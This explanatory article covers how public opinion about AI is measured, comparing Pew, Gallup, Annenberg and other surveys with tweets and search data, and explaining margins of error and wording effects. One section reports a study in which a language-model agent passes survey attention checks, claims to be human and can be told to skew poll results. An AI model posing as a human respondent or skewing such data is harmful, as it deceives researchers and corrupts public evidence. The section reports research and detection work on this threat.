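# Measuring shifts in public opinion about AI: surveys compared with online language and search data

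## What counts as public opinion, and what do surveys and online data each record?

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of views that members of a population hold about AI systems, the companies that build them and the rules that governments might impose on them. Polling organisations measure it by questioning samples of people, and they track change by repeating some questions, called tracking questions, in the same words for years. Other researchers infer opinion from online signals, which are measures taken from posts, searches or word use without asking anyone a question. Online data are cheap and almost immediate, whereas surveys take time and money and their results can trail behind events. Since at least 2010, researchers have explored whether online data could supplement polls or even replace them. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from the United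 States, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

### Direction, intensity, salience and policy support

An attitude is an evaluation of something, usually expressed as favour or disfavour. Its direction is the side a person takes, and its intensity is how strongly they take it. Salience is how much the issue matters to the person and how much attention they give it. Support for a policy is separate from an attitude towards AI, because a person can have a view of AI without having one on a particular law about it.

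Dana, an invented example, is a receptionist at a dental practice in Ohio. She mildly dislikes AI and would tell a pollster that it does more harm than good, but she goes weeks without thinking about the subject. She still uses a chatbot every working day to draft the practice's letters to insurers. If a pollster asks whether companies should need a licence to build powerful AI systems, she says yes, much as she would for pharmacists. Her dislike does not explain that answer, since plenty of people who like a technology want the state to license it, and a fiercer opponent might reject licences because they would make the industry respectable. Her daily use is behaviour, not an attitude, but a company that counted its users would group her with the enthusiasts.

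A summary that records only whether opinions are positive or negative leaves out how strongly people hold them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports an American poll in which 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good", so the strongest opinions were mostly negative.

Salience is the hardest of these ideas to pin down. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue from its status as a problem. An issue is important to people who care about it and hold real opinions on it. It is a problem for them if they are not getting what they want. Wlezien combines the two as a product:

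importance as a problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

Here *b* is the weight a person gives to the issue (each person's weights add up to 1 across all issues), *S* is the policy or outcome the person wants, and *Q* is the one that exists. In the simplest version of the model, a person asked to name the country's most important problem picks the issue with the largest product.

Suppose Dana gives AI a weight of 0.1 and the cost of living a weight of 0.5. On a ten-point scale, she stands 8 points from what she wants on AI and 4 points from what she wants on prices. Multiplying weight by distance gives 0.8 for AI and 2.0 for prices, so she names prices. If inflation then eases and the gap on prices shrinks to 1 point, the product for prices falls to 0.5. AI then becomes her answer, provided nothing else troubles her more, even though her view of AI has not changed.

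The question pollsters have used most often to measure salience asks people to name the country's most important problem, so answers may reflect current problems rather than lasting importance. Wlezien found that between 1973 and 2000 Americans named the economy more often when economic indicators weakened, as one would expect if this were true. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that asking for the most important "issue" instead produced strikingly similar answers. Answers also depend on the scope of the question. Few Americans name the environment when pollsters ask about the country today, but global warming and the environment ranked first when Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, asked about the world's future.

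In *The importance of salience*, Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) distinguish between seeing an issue as a problem and paying attention to it, by which they mean taking at least a little trouble to find out more. Either can occur without the other. Many people are vaguely worried about things they never look into, while a hobbyist who reads about every new AI model may see no problem. The study, which examined climate laws in the American states, therefore used two measures, a poll on how serious people thought climate change was and Google search data on environmental problems.

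### What a survey records

A survey records answers that a researcher has asked for, and the researcher chooses the people, words the question and supplies the options. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of the errors that arise in research on online data, uses presidential approval to show why this control matters. A pollster can ask people whether they approve of the way the president is doing the job. An analyst of posts has to decide whether a positive remark about the president expresses approval of the president's work or concerns something else, such as family life.

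Control has drawbacks, because people who know that a researcher is studying them may shade their answers to make a better impression, and even those with no interest in politics tend to give an opinion when asked. Some of Dana's support for licensing may have arisen this way, since she had no view until the pollster called.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random from a nearly complete list. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, perhaps after seeing an advertisement or in return for rewards. The American polling firm Gallup notes that nobody knows how likely any given person was to join such a panel. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, reviewing the debate among survey researchers, explain that statistical theory supports generalizing from a probability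 sample to the population, whereas an estimate from a self-selected sample depends entirely on the model the analyst uses to correct it.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples with 28 facts from high-quality government sources, including smoking, marital status and the 2020 vote. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Opt-in errors can be much larger on questions about attitudes. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's randomly recruited panel.

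Some respondents in online opt-in polls are bogus. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing them generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably. Answers written by chatbots seem to be a smaller problem for now. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of weekly users to 712,930 submissions on a high-quality research platform and found AI help in about 1% of them. The rate may be higher on lower-quality platforms.

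Probability samples also fall short of their definition, because pollsters can't control who responds. In the June 2026 survey behind Pew's recent AI figures, 86% of invited panel members took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). Contacting people at random does not necessarily produce a random sample, according to the notes in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, from the US federal agency ACF.

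### What posts, searches and slang record

A post is a public statement that its author chose to make without a researcher's prompting, so it avoids some of the artificiality of an interview. But the author has an audience in mind, and the platform shapes what is easy to express. Sen and colleagues list several such influences: length limits, displays of trending topics, buttons that allow only approval, and users' guesses about which opinions will be unpopular. People who post also select themselves, so those who have never posted about AI are missing from the data, and some accounts belong to businesses or automated programs.

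Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared what the same people posted on Twitter and told pollsters. They took 1,129 Americans who had volunteered their Twitter handles in surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic, read tweets they had posted about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and judged which side each person was on. Many judgements matched the survey answers. But among people judged to favour vaccines or masks who had taken a side in the survey, around 30% had taken the opposite side. The researchers could hardly ever identify a neutral author with confidence, so people who had given neutral survey answers were almost absent from the judgements based on tweets.

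Timing explains part of this mismatch, because people tended to tweet about a subject well after the survey, when they had made up their minds. It cannot explain all of it, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, whatever the interval between them.

The judges had the most trouble with tweets about lockdowns. Parents worn out by teaching their children at home complained about it online, but many of them supported lockdowns on health grounds. Their tweets show the difference between sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, and stance, the position a text takes for or against a named target. The two often differ. For example, a post celebrating a film studio's decision to scrap its AI-generated posters is positive in tone but takes a stance against AI.

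*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) tested how well a tweet's tone predicts its stance. Annotators labelled more than 4,000 tweets on five subjects, including abortion, feminism and climate change, once for stance and once for tone. The researchers then scored a system that was given the correct tone of every tweet and used the most favourable rule for turning tone into stance. On a scale to 100 that rewards both finding the right tweets and avoiding false matches, it averaged 53.1 across the five subjects, against a baseline of 40.1 for a system that always chose the most common stance. On climate change it scored below the baseline, 34.3 against 42.1. One reason tone is an imperfect guide to stance is that people often attack a thing by talking about something else. In about a quarter of the tweets that opposed a target, the opinion was about another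 person or thing. One tweet, for example, implied opposition to Trump by praising Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate.

A search is a private request for information. The privacy removes one motive for pretence, but a search doesn't show what the person thinks. A frightened employee, a student with an essay to write and a reporter may all type "AI job losses". The choice of search terms also causes errors. Sen and colleagues give the example of counting searches for "Trump" to measure interest in the president, which would include people looking up Melania Trump or the phrase "playing a trump card" and miss people who typed "the president". When search records aren't linked to accounts, an analyst can't assume that a thousand searches came from a thousand people. Dana's only search about AI this year was for a way to switch off an AI feature on her phone. It would count as attention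 to AI in the totals, which would not show that she was annoyed.

A person's use of a slang word reflects a choice of expression. "Clanker", an insult for robots and chatbots, is an AI pejorative, a derogatory word whose force comes from current conflict over AI. A person may use it in anger, copy it from a friend because it is funny, or quote it to object to it. Mohammad and colleagues planned for similar cases in their instructions to annotators. They warned that a tweet may merely echo someone else's position, and they gave sarcasm and mockery a separate label because a person may enjoy mocking something while holding a low opinion of it. Counting a word therefore measures how far it has spread, but measuring how much hostility spread with it requires evidence from context.

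### Nowcasts, leading indicators and benchmarks

*Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines nowcasting as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. Economists need it because official figures arrive late. The first estimate of US economic output comes about a month after the quarter it describes, so they estimate the figure from data that appear sooner. A nowcast of opinion would use this week's posts to estimate what a survey would find this week, and a forecast would use them to estimate what next year's survey will find. Any method has to beat the persistence baseline, the forecast that the next value will equal the last one. Bańbura and colleagues report that economists' forecasts of output do much better than a similarly simple rule, constant growth, only at very short range, chiefly for the current quarter.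 The persistence baseline is likely to be hard to beat when opinion changes slowly.

A leading indicator is a measure that regularly moves before what it is meant to predict. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has used such indicators since the 1970s to give early signs of turns in the economy. Its statisticians compare each candidate with a reference series and classify it as leading if its turning points typically come more than two months earlier (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012, *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*). The candidate must also keep a fairly steady lead, avoid false signals and missed turns, and have an economic reason for its connection to the reference series. A burst of angry posts before one AI law would not meet that standard, because one case is not enough to establish a steady lead or to tell how many earlier bursts led to nothing.

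This kind of test checks a signal against a benchmark series, a measurement the analyst trusts. For public attitudes, the usual benchmark is a tracking question that pollsters put to a probability sample. It has all the faults described above, and there is no official record of what people think of AI to check it against. Pew's test against government data covered facts, and a panel that is accurate about smoking could still be wrong about attitudes. All three probability-based panels in the test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, evidently because people who take part in civic life are also more likely to join panels. These people may well think about AI policy more than others do.

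Surveys can still serve as a benchmark because analysts can study their main faults and partly correct for them. Pollsters know whom they invited, ask about the attitude directly and can publish the exact wording. Constant errors also cancel out in comparisons over time. If a panel overstates concern about AI by 4 points every year, the measured change between years is still correct. This no longer works if the error changes, for instance because worried people become more willing to answer. Joseph and colleagues decline to treat either surveys or posts as the better measure, since surveys record what people report when asked and posts record what they choose to express. That is fair for studying public argument, but posts are a weaker measure of the views of all adults, many of whom never post.

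Whether a signal matches what the public thinks is a separate question from whether it comes before government decisions. A benchmark series can settle the first. A signal that fails that test can still precede decisions, because legislators may respond to a small, attentive group whose posts misrepresent the population. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe argue that such groups can influence policy out of proportion to their numbers. Conversely, a survey may accurately record majority support for a law that opponents in the legislature can block. To answer the second question, a researcher needs a dated list of government decisions, a signal that was visible before each date, and a count of the times the signal rose and no decision followed.

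## What do surveys show about attitudes to AI, and how small a change can they detect?

Few pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI for more than two or three years. Our World in Data, a research site, lists two trackers from the British firm YouGov among the rare sources of comparable long-run figures. They cover how worried workers are that machines will take their jobs and whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence, and YouGov updates them twice a year. The nearest thing to a benchmark series on general feeling about AI comes from Pew, which has asked its randomly recruited panel every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

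### When did opinion move?

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every reading for all adults. The last two columns below give the share of each of two age groups who were more concerned than excited. All figures are percentages.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
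| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Since then the figure for all adults has stayed between 50% and 52%. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so many respondents had probably not yet tried it or heard much about it.

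In 2021, Pew worded the question slightly differently, opening with a short definition and asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The next survey used the present wording and found nearly the same level of concern, so the change probably mattered little. It can't explain the jump, because Pew used identical wording in the surveys just before and after it.

Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has changed within age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) emphasises that concern among under-30s has kept rising, to 55%. Its figures also show that concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points over the same three years, which roughly cancels the rise among the young.

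Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show attitudes to AI warming for two years and then cooling, in a period when Pew's total hardly moved. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%.

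Gallup and Pew disagree partly because their series start at different times. Gallup's figures begin in 2023, after the jump that dominates Pew's, so Gallup could not have recorded it. The rest of the disagreement comes from older adults, since the two organisations agree closely on younger ones. Gallup's "more harm" share among under-30s was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's figure for the same group also fell by 3 points in 2024, then rose by 8 points in each of the next two years.

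If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the figures for people aged 30 and over can be estimated by subtracting the under-30s from the overall results. In this older group, the share answering "more harm" in Gallup's surveys fell from about 43% to 30% between 2023 and 2025, then recovered to 37%. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited fell about a third as far, from about 55% to 51%, and stayed there.

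Gallup and Pew could plausibly record different changes in opinion because their questions are worded differently. Suppose Dana, a receptionist in Ohio, told Gallup in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. By 2025 a chatbot had saved her many hours of letter-writing, and she switched to "equal amounts". A year later her employer cut a colleague's hours, and she switched back. If she had told Pew throughout that she was more concerned than excited, Gallup would have recorded two changes in her opinion and Pew none.

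Pew and Gallup surveys both show Americans becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, recorded 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. So Americans can grow more pessimistic about one effect of AI while their overall balance of concern and excitement stays the same.

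The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a third probability-based series, which has only two surveys so far. The Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next 10 years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Neither change was statistically significant, but opposition to local data centres rose sharply.

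### The margin on a change

Whether Pew's move from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 means anything depends on how much two samples would differ by chance if opinion had stayed still. The standard error of a share measures that variation:

standard error = √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share, *n* is the number of respondents and *d* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling plan inflate the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The 95% margin on one share is 1.96 standard errors. For a change between two separate samples, the two errors combine:

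margin on the change = 1.96 × √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²)

Pollsters often publish the margin of error but not the design effect, which can be calculated from the margin and the sample size. Pew Research Center puts the margin for its 3,488 respondents in June 2026 at 1.8 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.66 points, so the design effect is the square of 1.8/1.66, or about 1.18. It is low because Pew draws each sample from its panel in proportions that already resemble the population, so the responses need less weighting.

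Pew had 5,023 respondents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If the design effect was also 1.18 that year, the standard errors are 0.77 points for 2025 and 0.92 for 2026. The margin of error on the change is then 1.96 × √(0.77² + 0.92²), or about 2.3 points. The observed change of 2 points is smaller than that. With Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, the margin would be 2.8 points.

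Rounding makes the comparison less precise still. A published 50% could be anything from 49.5% to 50.5%, and a published 52% anything from 51.5% to 52.5%, so the gap between the two samples before rounding lies between 1 and 3 points. Only a gap near the top of that range would exceed the margin.

If opinion had truly moved by 2.3 points, the same size as the margin, Pew would miss the change about half the time, because chance would push the measured change below the margin. A real change would have to be about 3.4 points for two surveys of these sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take roughly 23,000 respondents in each survey.

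The large changes are well beyond the margin of error for a difference between two surveys. Pew's 14-point rise between 2022 and 2023 compares with a margin of about 2.5 points, even if only 3,488 people had been surveyed each year. The 7-point rise in expected job losses is more than three times its margin. Gallup's 8-point rise in "more harm" also exceeds its margin, which would be 3 points if each survey had about 3,270 respondents, as the 2026 one did, and a design effect of 1.7.

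Changes within age groups are harder to detect. Under-30s made up 16% of Annenberg's respondents in June and July. If the same was true of Pew's, the margin of error on a year's change among them is about 6 points, so Pew's latest 8-point rise is probably real. Gallup's similar rise makes that more likely. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected a negative impact fell from 53% to 47%, but with only 222 respondents of that age in the first survey and 213 in the second, the margin is about 12 points. The fall therefore doesn't contradict the other results, and the surveys were too small to confirm them.

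Surveying the same people twice makes it possible to detect smaller changes, because much of the chance difference between two samples comes from their containing different people. Annenberg's summer survey included 1,241 people who had also taken part in the spring. Treating the two surveys as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 4.8 points on the change in negative expectations, while measuring the change in each person's own answer gives 3.7 points. Pew draws each year's sample from a standing panel, so some people probably answered in both years, and the true margin on its change may be a little under 2.3 points.

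No online signal can reliably beat the persistence baseline, which forecasts no change, at predicting Pew's overall figure. Since August 2023, that baseline would have been wrong by 1, 1 and 2 points, which is no more than sampling noise. Under-30s are a fairer test because the same forecast would have missed by 8 points in both 2025 and 2026.

### The effect of wording and of a middle answer

Roser's November 2026 comparison of five probability-based American surveys found more negative than positive answers in every one, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, which 37% and 52% of respondents chose, respectively, and only 9% gave the favourable answer in each survey. The Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked in September, without offering a middle answer, whether AI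 would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In response, 53% said harm and 34% said good, little changed from 55% and 34% in March.

Question wording also matters within a single panel. In February 2026, Pew asked its panel about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years and included "not sure" among the answers (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only 40% expected a negative effect, and 16% expected a positive one. Four months later, 52% were more concerned than excited. The table compares these results with one from YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel.

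| Poll, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feeling about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US, 10 years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on society, 20 years | 40 | 31 | 16 |
| YouGov, March | Effects on society | 47 | 27 | 16 |
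| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in daily life | 53 | None offered | 34 |

Respondents weren't randomly assigned to these wordings, and the polls also differ in date and method, so the table can't isolate the effect of the middle answer. Across the polls, the ratio of negative to positive answers ranges from about 1.6 to 1 to nearly 6 to 1.

The labels on survey answers also affect results. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 adult citizens in January about AI's effects on society, and 26% chose "very positive" or "somewhat positive". In March YouGov changed these labels to "entirely" and "mostly" positive, and the total was 16%. In April YouGov (2026) returned to the January labels, and the total was 31%. Treated as a single series, these figures would suggest that optimism fell by 10 points and then almost doubled within a month. Few people believe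 that AI's effects will be entirely positive, and "mostly" is stronger than "somewhat". The middle answer also changed. People who expected both great benefits and great harms could choose "equally positive and negative" in March, but the January option, "neither positive nor negative", didn't describe their view.

A "not sure" option draws people away from some answers more than others. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% chose "too fast", 8% "too slowly" and a quarter "about the right pace". When Gottfried and colleagues asked Pew's panel a similar question in February, 16% said they were not sure. "Too quickly" still drew 63%, but "too slowly" fell to 2% and "the right pace" to 19%. If opinion was similar in the two months, most of those who were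 not sure would otherwise have said the pace was right or too slow.

The difference is larger on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much, and only 1% were not sure. In another American survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% expected federal rules not to go far enough, 27% expected them to go too far, and more than a third were unsure. People were judging what the government had done in the first survey and predicting what it would do in the second, and the second evidently made it easier to have no view.

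A change of tone in a headline therefore needs checking against the question the poll asked. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in the third week of September. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on harm and good barely changed between March and September. Both results can be right, because more people may come to think the risks are very serious without changing their minds about the balance of harm and good in their own lives.

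### Opt-in panels and automated answers

Roser deliberately left opt-in polls out of the comparison because of results like the one on Holocaust denial. The gap there, 20% against 3%, probably reflects who fills in the questionnaires more than what young Americans believe. People who answer carelessly for the rewards tend to say yes, since agreeing may qualify them for more paid surveys. If such people account for the whole gap and all of them said yes, they would make up about 17.5% of the young respondents, since 17.5% plus 3% of the remaining 82.5% comes to 20%.

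The same group would distort the results of a question about AI less. If 17.5% of Pew's respondents had clicked at random among the three answers on concern and excitement, the share more excited than concerned would have gone from 9% to about 13%, and the share more concerned from 52% to about 49%. Random answers distort the measured share of rare opinions most, so an opt-in poll is least reliable when it reports that a surprisingly large minority holds an extreme view. Polls could still measure trends if this error stayed constant, but that is a risky assumption as AI agents that can complete questionnaires spread.

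Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent. One part read the survey page and entered the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, chose answers to fit an invented person with randomly drawn age, income, education and politics, and kept a record of earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Asked to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if a language model, it typed 17 every time. One flaw was that it named 75% of state capitals correctly, an implausibly high score for an ordinary respondent. Westwood also found that a user could instruct it to skew a poll's results.

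The experiment showed that an agent can complete a questionnaire convincingly. Critics have focused on how many actually do, which it did not show. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflated three things: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, an agent that completes one survey when someone hands it a link, and an agent that joins a panel and keeps a convincing identity there for months. Only the last would threaten a well-run panel on a large scale, and nobody had shown it happening. They also point out that Westwood withheld the code. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the critics works for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, and another used to advise it.

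Prolific has also tested its own checker, which correctly classified 125 questionnaires completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. This would be weak evidence alone, because Prolific has a product to protect, but an academic team reached a similar view of the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to participants on seven platforms and to 211 people whom they watched complete it in person. They used the in-person group to discard tests that real people often failed. In that group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific and 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace.

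Some of those failures may not be agents. A person who looks up an answer and pastes it in could also fail, and unusual typing alone accounted for 37 of the 41 points on the worst platform. But Zhang and colleagues showed that the suspect answers change results. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, participants on that platform gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the verified humans. Removing the flagged answers lowered the platform's average to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the humans' 0.85. The researchers also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. Nobody detected it, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the participants earned $1.

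None of the seven platforms supplied the probability-based AI series described above. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, AI agents are a much greater threat to samples they can volunteer for than to samples whose participants researchers pick in advance. Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so a fraudster can't create panel members at will, though an invited member could still use a chatbot to answer the questionnaire. Pew removed two respondents from the June 2026 survey after checking for people who skipped many questions or always ticked the first or last answer.

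### Gaps, delays and loose opinions

Even a good survey measures opinion only at the time of its interviews. The two Pew surveys on either side of the 2023 jump in concern were nearly eight months apart, so they can't show whether concern rose within a few weeks or steadily over the whole period. Results are also published after a delay. Pew finished interviews for *Americans and AI 2026* on 23 February and published the results on 17 June, almost four months later, while the AP-NORC poll took ten days. Researchers comparing a survey with online data should use the interview dates, because using the publication date would make online changes seem to come earlier relative to the survey than they did.

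Published margins of error cover only chance error, and non-response is the larger unknown. Pew's 3% cumulative response rate comes from multiplying the rates at four steps. Twelve percent of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members sampled answered. Pew weights the results to match the population on characteristics including age, education, race, party, past vote, religion, internet use and volunteering. Weighting on internet use should help with questions about AI, but Pew cannot weight on dislike of AI itself because no official figure exists for how many Americans dislike it. If people who distrust technology are less likely to join an online panel than others of the same age, education and internet habits, the weights will not correct for it.

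Some of the opinions are also loosely held. Annenberg compared the answers that the same people gave about four months apart. Excluding people who were unsure either time, answers on the expected impact of AI correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Many people therefore gave a different answer the second time, and since the overall results hardly changed, those moves must largely have cancelled out. Some may have been real changes of mind and some a matter of mood. Even reports of how often people had used AI in the past month correlated at only 0.66.

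Unfamiliarity explains part of this. In March 2026, 34% of Americans said in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything", with no clear change from a year earlier. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 23% told Annenberg in the spring that they didn't know what its impact on the country would be, compared with 5% of heavy users. Opinions also vary by area. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, compared with 6% and 69% for privacy and data security. Answers may therefore shift with what respondents have in mind when they hear "AI", especially if one of these areas has been in the news lately.

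### Other countries

American attitudes are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey, covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. In that survey, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said these products and services made them nervous. Stanford HAI, which reproduces these figures, places North American and European countries towards the nervous, unexcited end of the range and ranks China and Indonesia as the most excited. More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the survey, compared with an average of 54%.

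Pew Research Center asked a different question for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and found that more people were concerned than excited about the use of AI. This need not conflict with the Ipsos results, because someone can think the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks and still be more concerned than excited.

Ipsos' international surveys support Pew's findings on timing. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between Ipsos' 2022 and 2023 surveys, a change it attributes to ChatGPT, and have shifted little since.

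Small changes in a single country's results need the same caution as small changes in US results. The 2025 Monitor averaged about 770 respondents per country, so even with perfect random samples the margin of error on a year's change in one country would be about 5 points. The 14-point rise in nervousness that Ipsos recorded in India exceeds that margin, but the 2-point rise in excitement there does not. The global average has a much smaller margin, but it can also shift because Ipsos has changed the set of participating countries over the years. Samples in poorer countries can also differ from the population. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in a separate online survey of 48,340 people, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, were disproportionately urban and highly educated. That survey's figure for regular use of AI at work in Nigeria, above 80%, probably overstates use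 in the wider workforce.

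## Have social media posts ever tracked polls or elections?

Tweets have matched American polls closely for a year or two at a time, but most of the matches did not hold when researchers looked at other years. One of the earliest tests, *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010), compared the tone of a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009 with polls on economic confidence, presidential approval and voting intention. The pollsters had all dialled telephone numbers at random, so the polls were reasonable benchmarks.

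### Tweets about jobs and consumer confidence

O'Connor and colleagues picked out messages by keyword: "economy", "job" and "jobs" for economic confidence, "obama" for presidential approval, and "obama" and "mccain" for the 2008 election. They counted a message as positive if it contained any word from a list of positive words and negative if it contained any word from a negative list, so one message could be both. Each day's score was a ratio:

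*x*(*t*) = positive messages on day *t* ÷ negative messages on day *t*

The word lists caused many errors. "Will" was on the positive list because of the noun, so thousands of messages counted as positive merely for containing the verb. The researchers expected such errors to cancel out over enough messages, provided the errors were unrelated to opinion.

Because the score jumped about from day to day, they averaged it over the past *k* days:

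*MA*(*t*) = [*x*(*t*) + *x*(*t* − 1) + … + *x*(*t* − *k* + 1)] ÷ *k*

They then compared this average with the poll result *y* from *L* days later:

*y*(*t* + *L*) = *b* + *a* × *MA*(*t*) + error

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. A positive *L* means that the tweets came before the poll.

The tone of "jobs" tweets correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's daily index of economic confidence, using a 15-day average and no lead. The highest correlation with a 30-day average was 0.79. The tone of "jobs" tweets correlated at 0.64 with the University of Michigan's monthly Index of Consumer Sentiment when the tweets led the index by 50 days. The tone of tweets about Obama correlated at 0.73 with presidential approval in 2009 but had almost no correlation (−0.08) with election polls in 2008.

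Other results in the paper gave reason for caution. Tweets containing "job" correlated at only 0.10 with the Gallup index, and those containing "economy" at 0.07. A real link between economic talk and economic confidence should not depend on whether a tweet says "job" or "jobs". The number of tweets mentioning Obama correlated at 0.79 with his share in the election polls, but the number mentioning his opponent, McCain, also correlated with Obama's share, at 0.74. Both counts probably followed the volume of election news, most of which was good for Obama.

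Tweets also failed to beat a version of the persistence baseline. When O'Connor and colleagues forecast the Gallup index a month ahead, forecasts from tweets correlated at 0.775 with the actual results, compared with 0.804 for forecasts from the index's own current value. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.810, which increased the share of variation explained (the squared correlation) from about 65% to 66%. Tweets added almost nothing in 2008 and early 2009, when confidence collapsed, and began to help only in mid-2009.

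### The link breaks

Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, tried to explain why the tone of "jobs" tweets had stopped tracking survey answers about the economy. Some of them had earlier reproduced the relationship and strengthened it. In data up to the end of 2011, the tone of these tweets correlated at 0.84 with answers to a Michigan survey question about whether the country would have good or bad times financially over the next year. From 2012 the correlation was small and negative.

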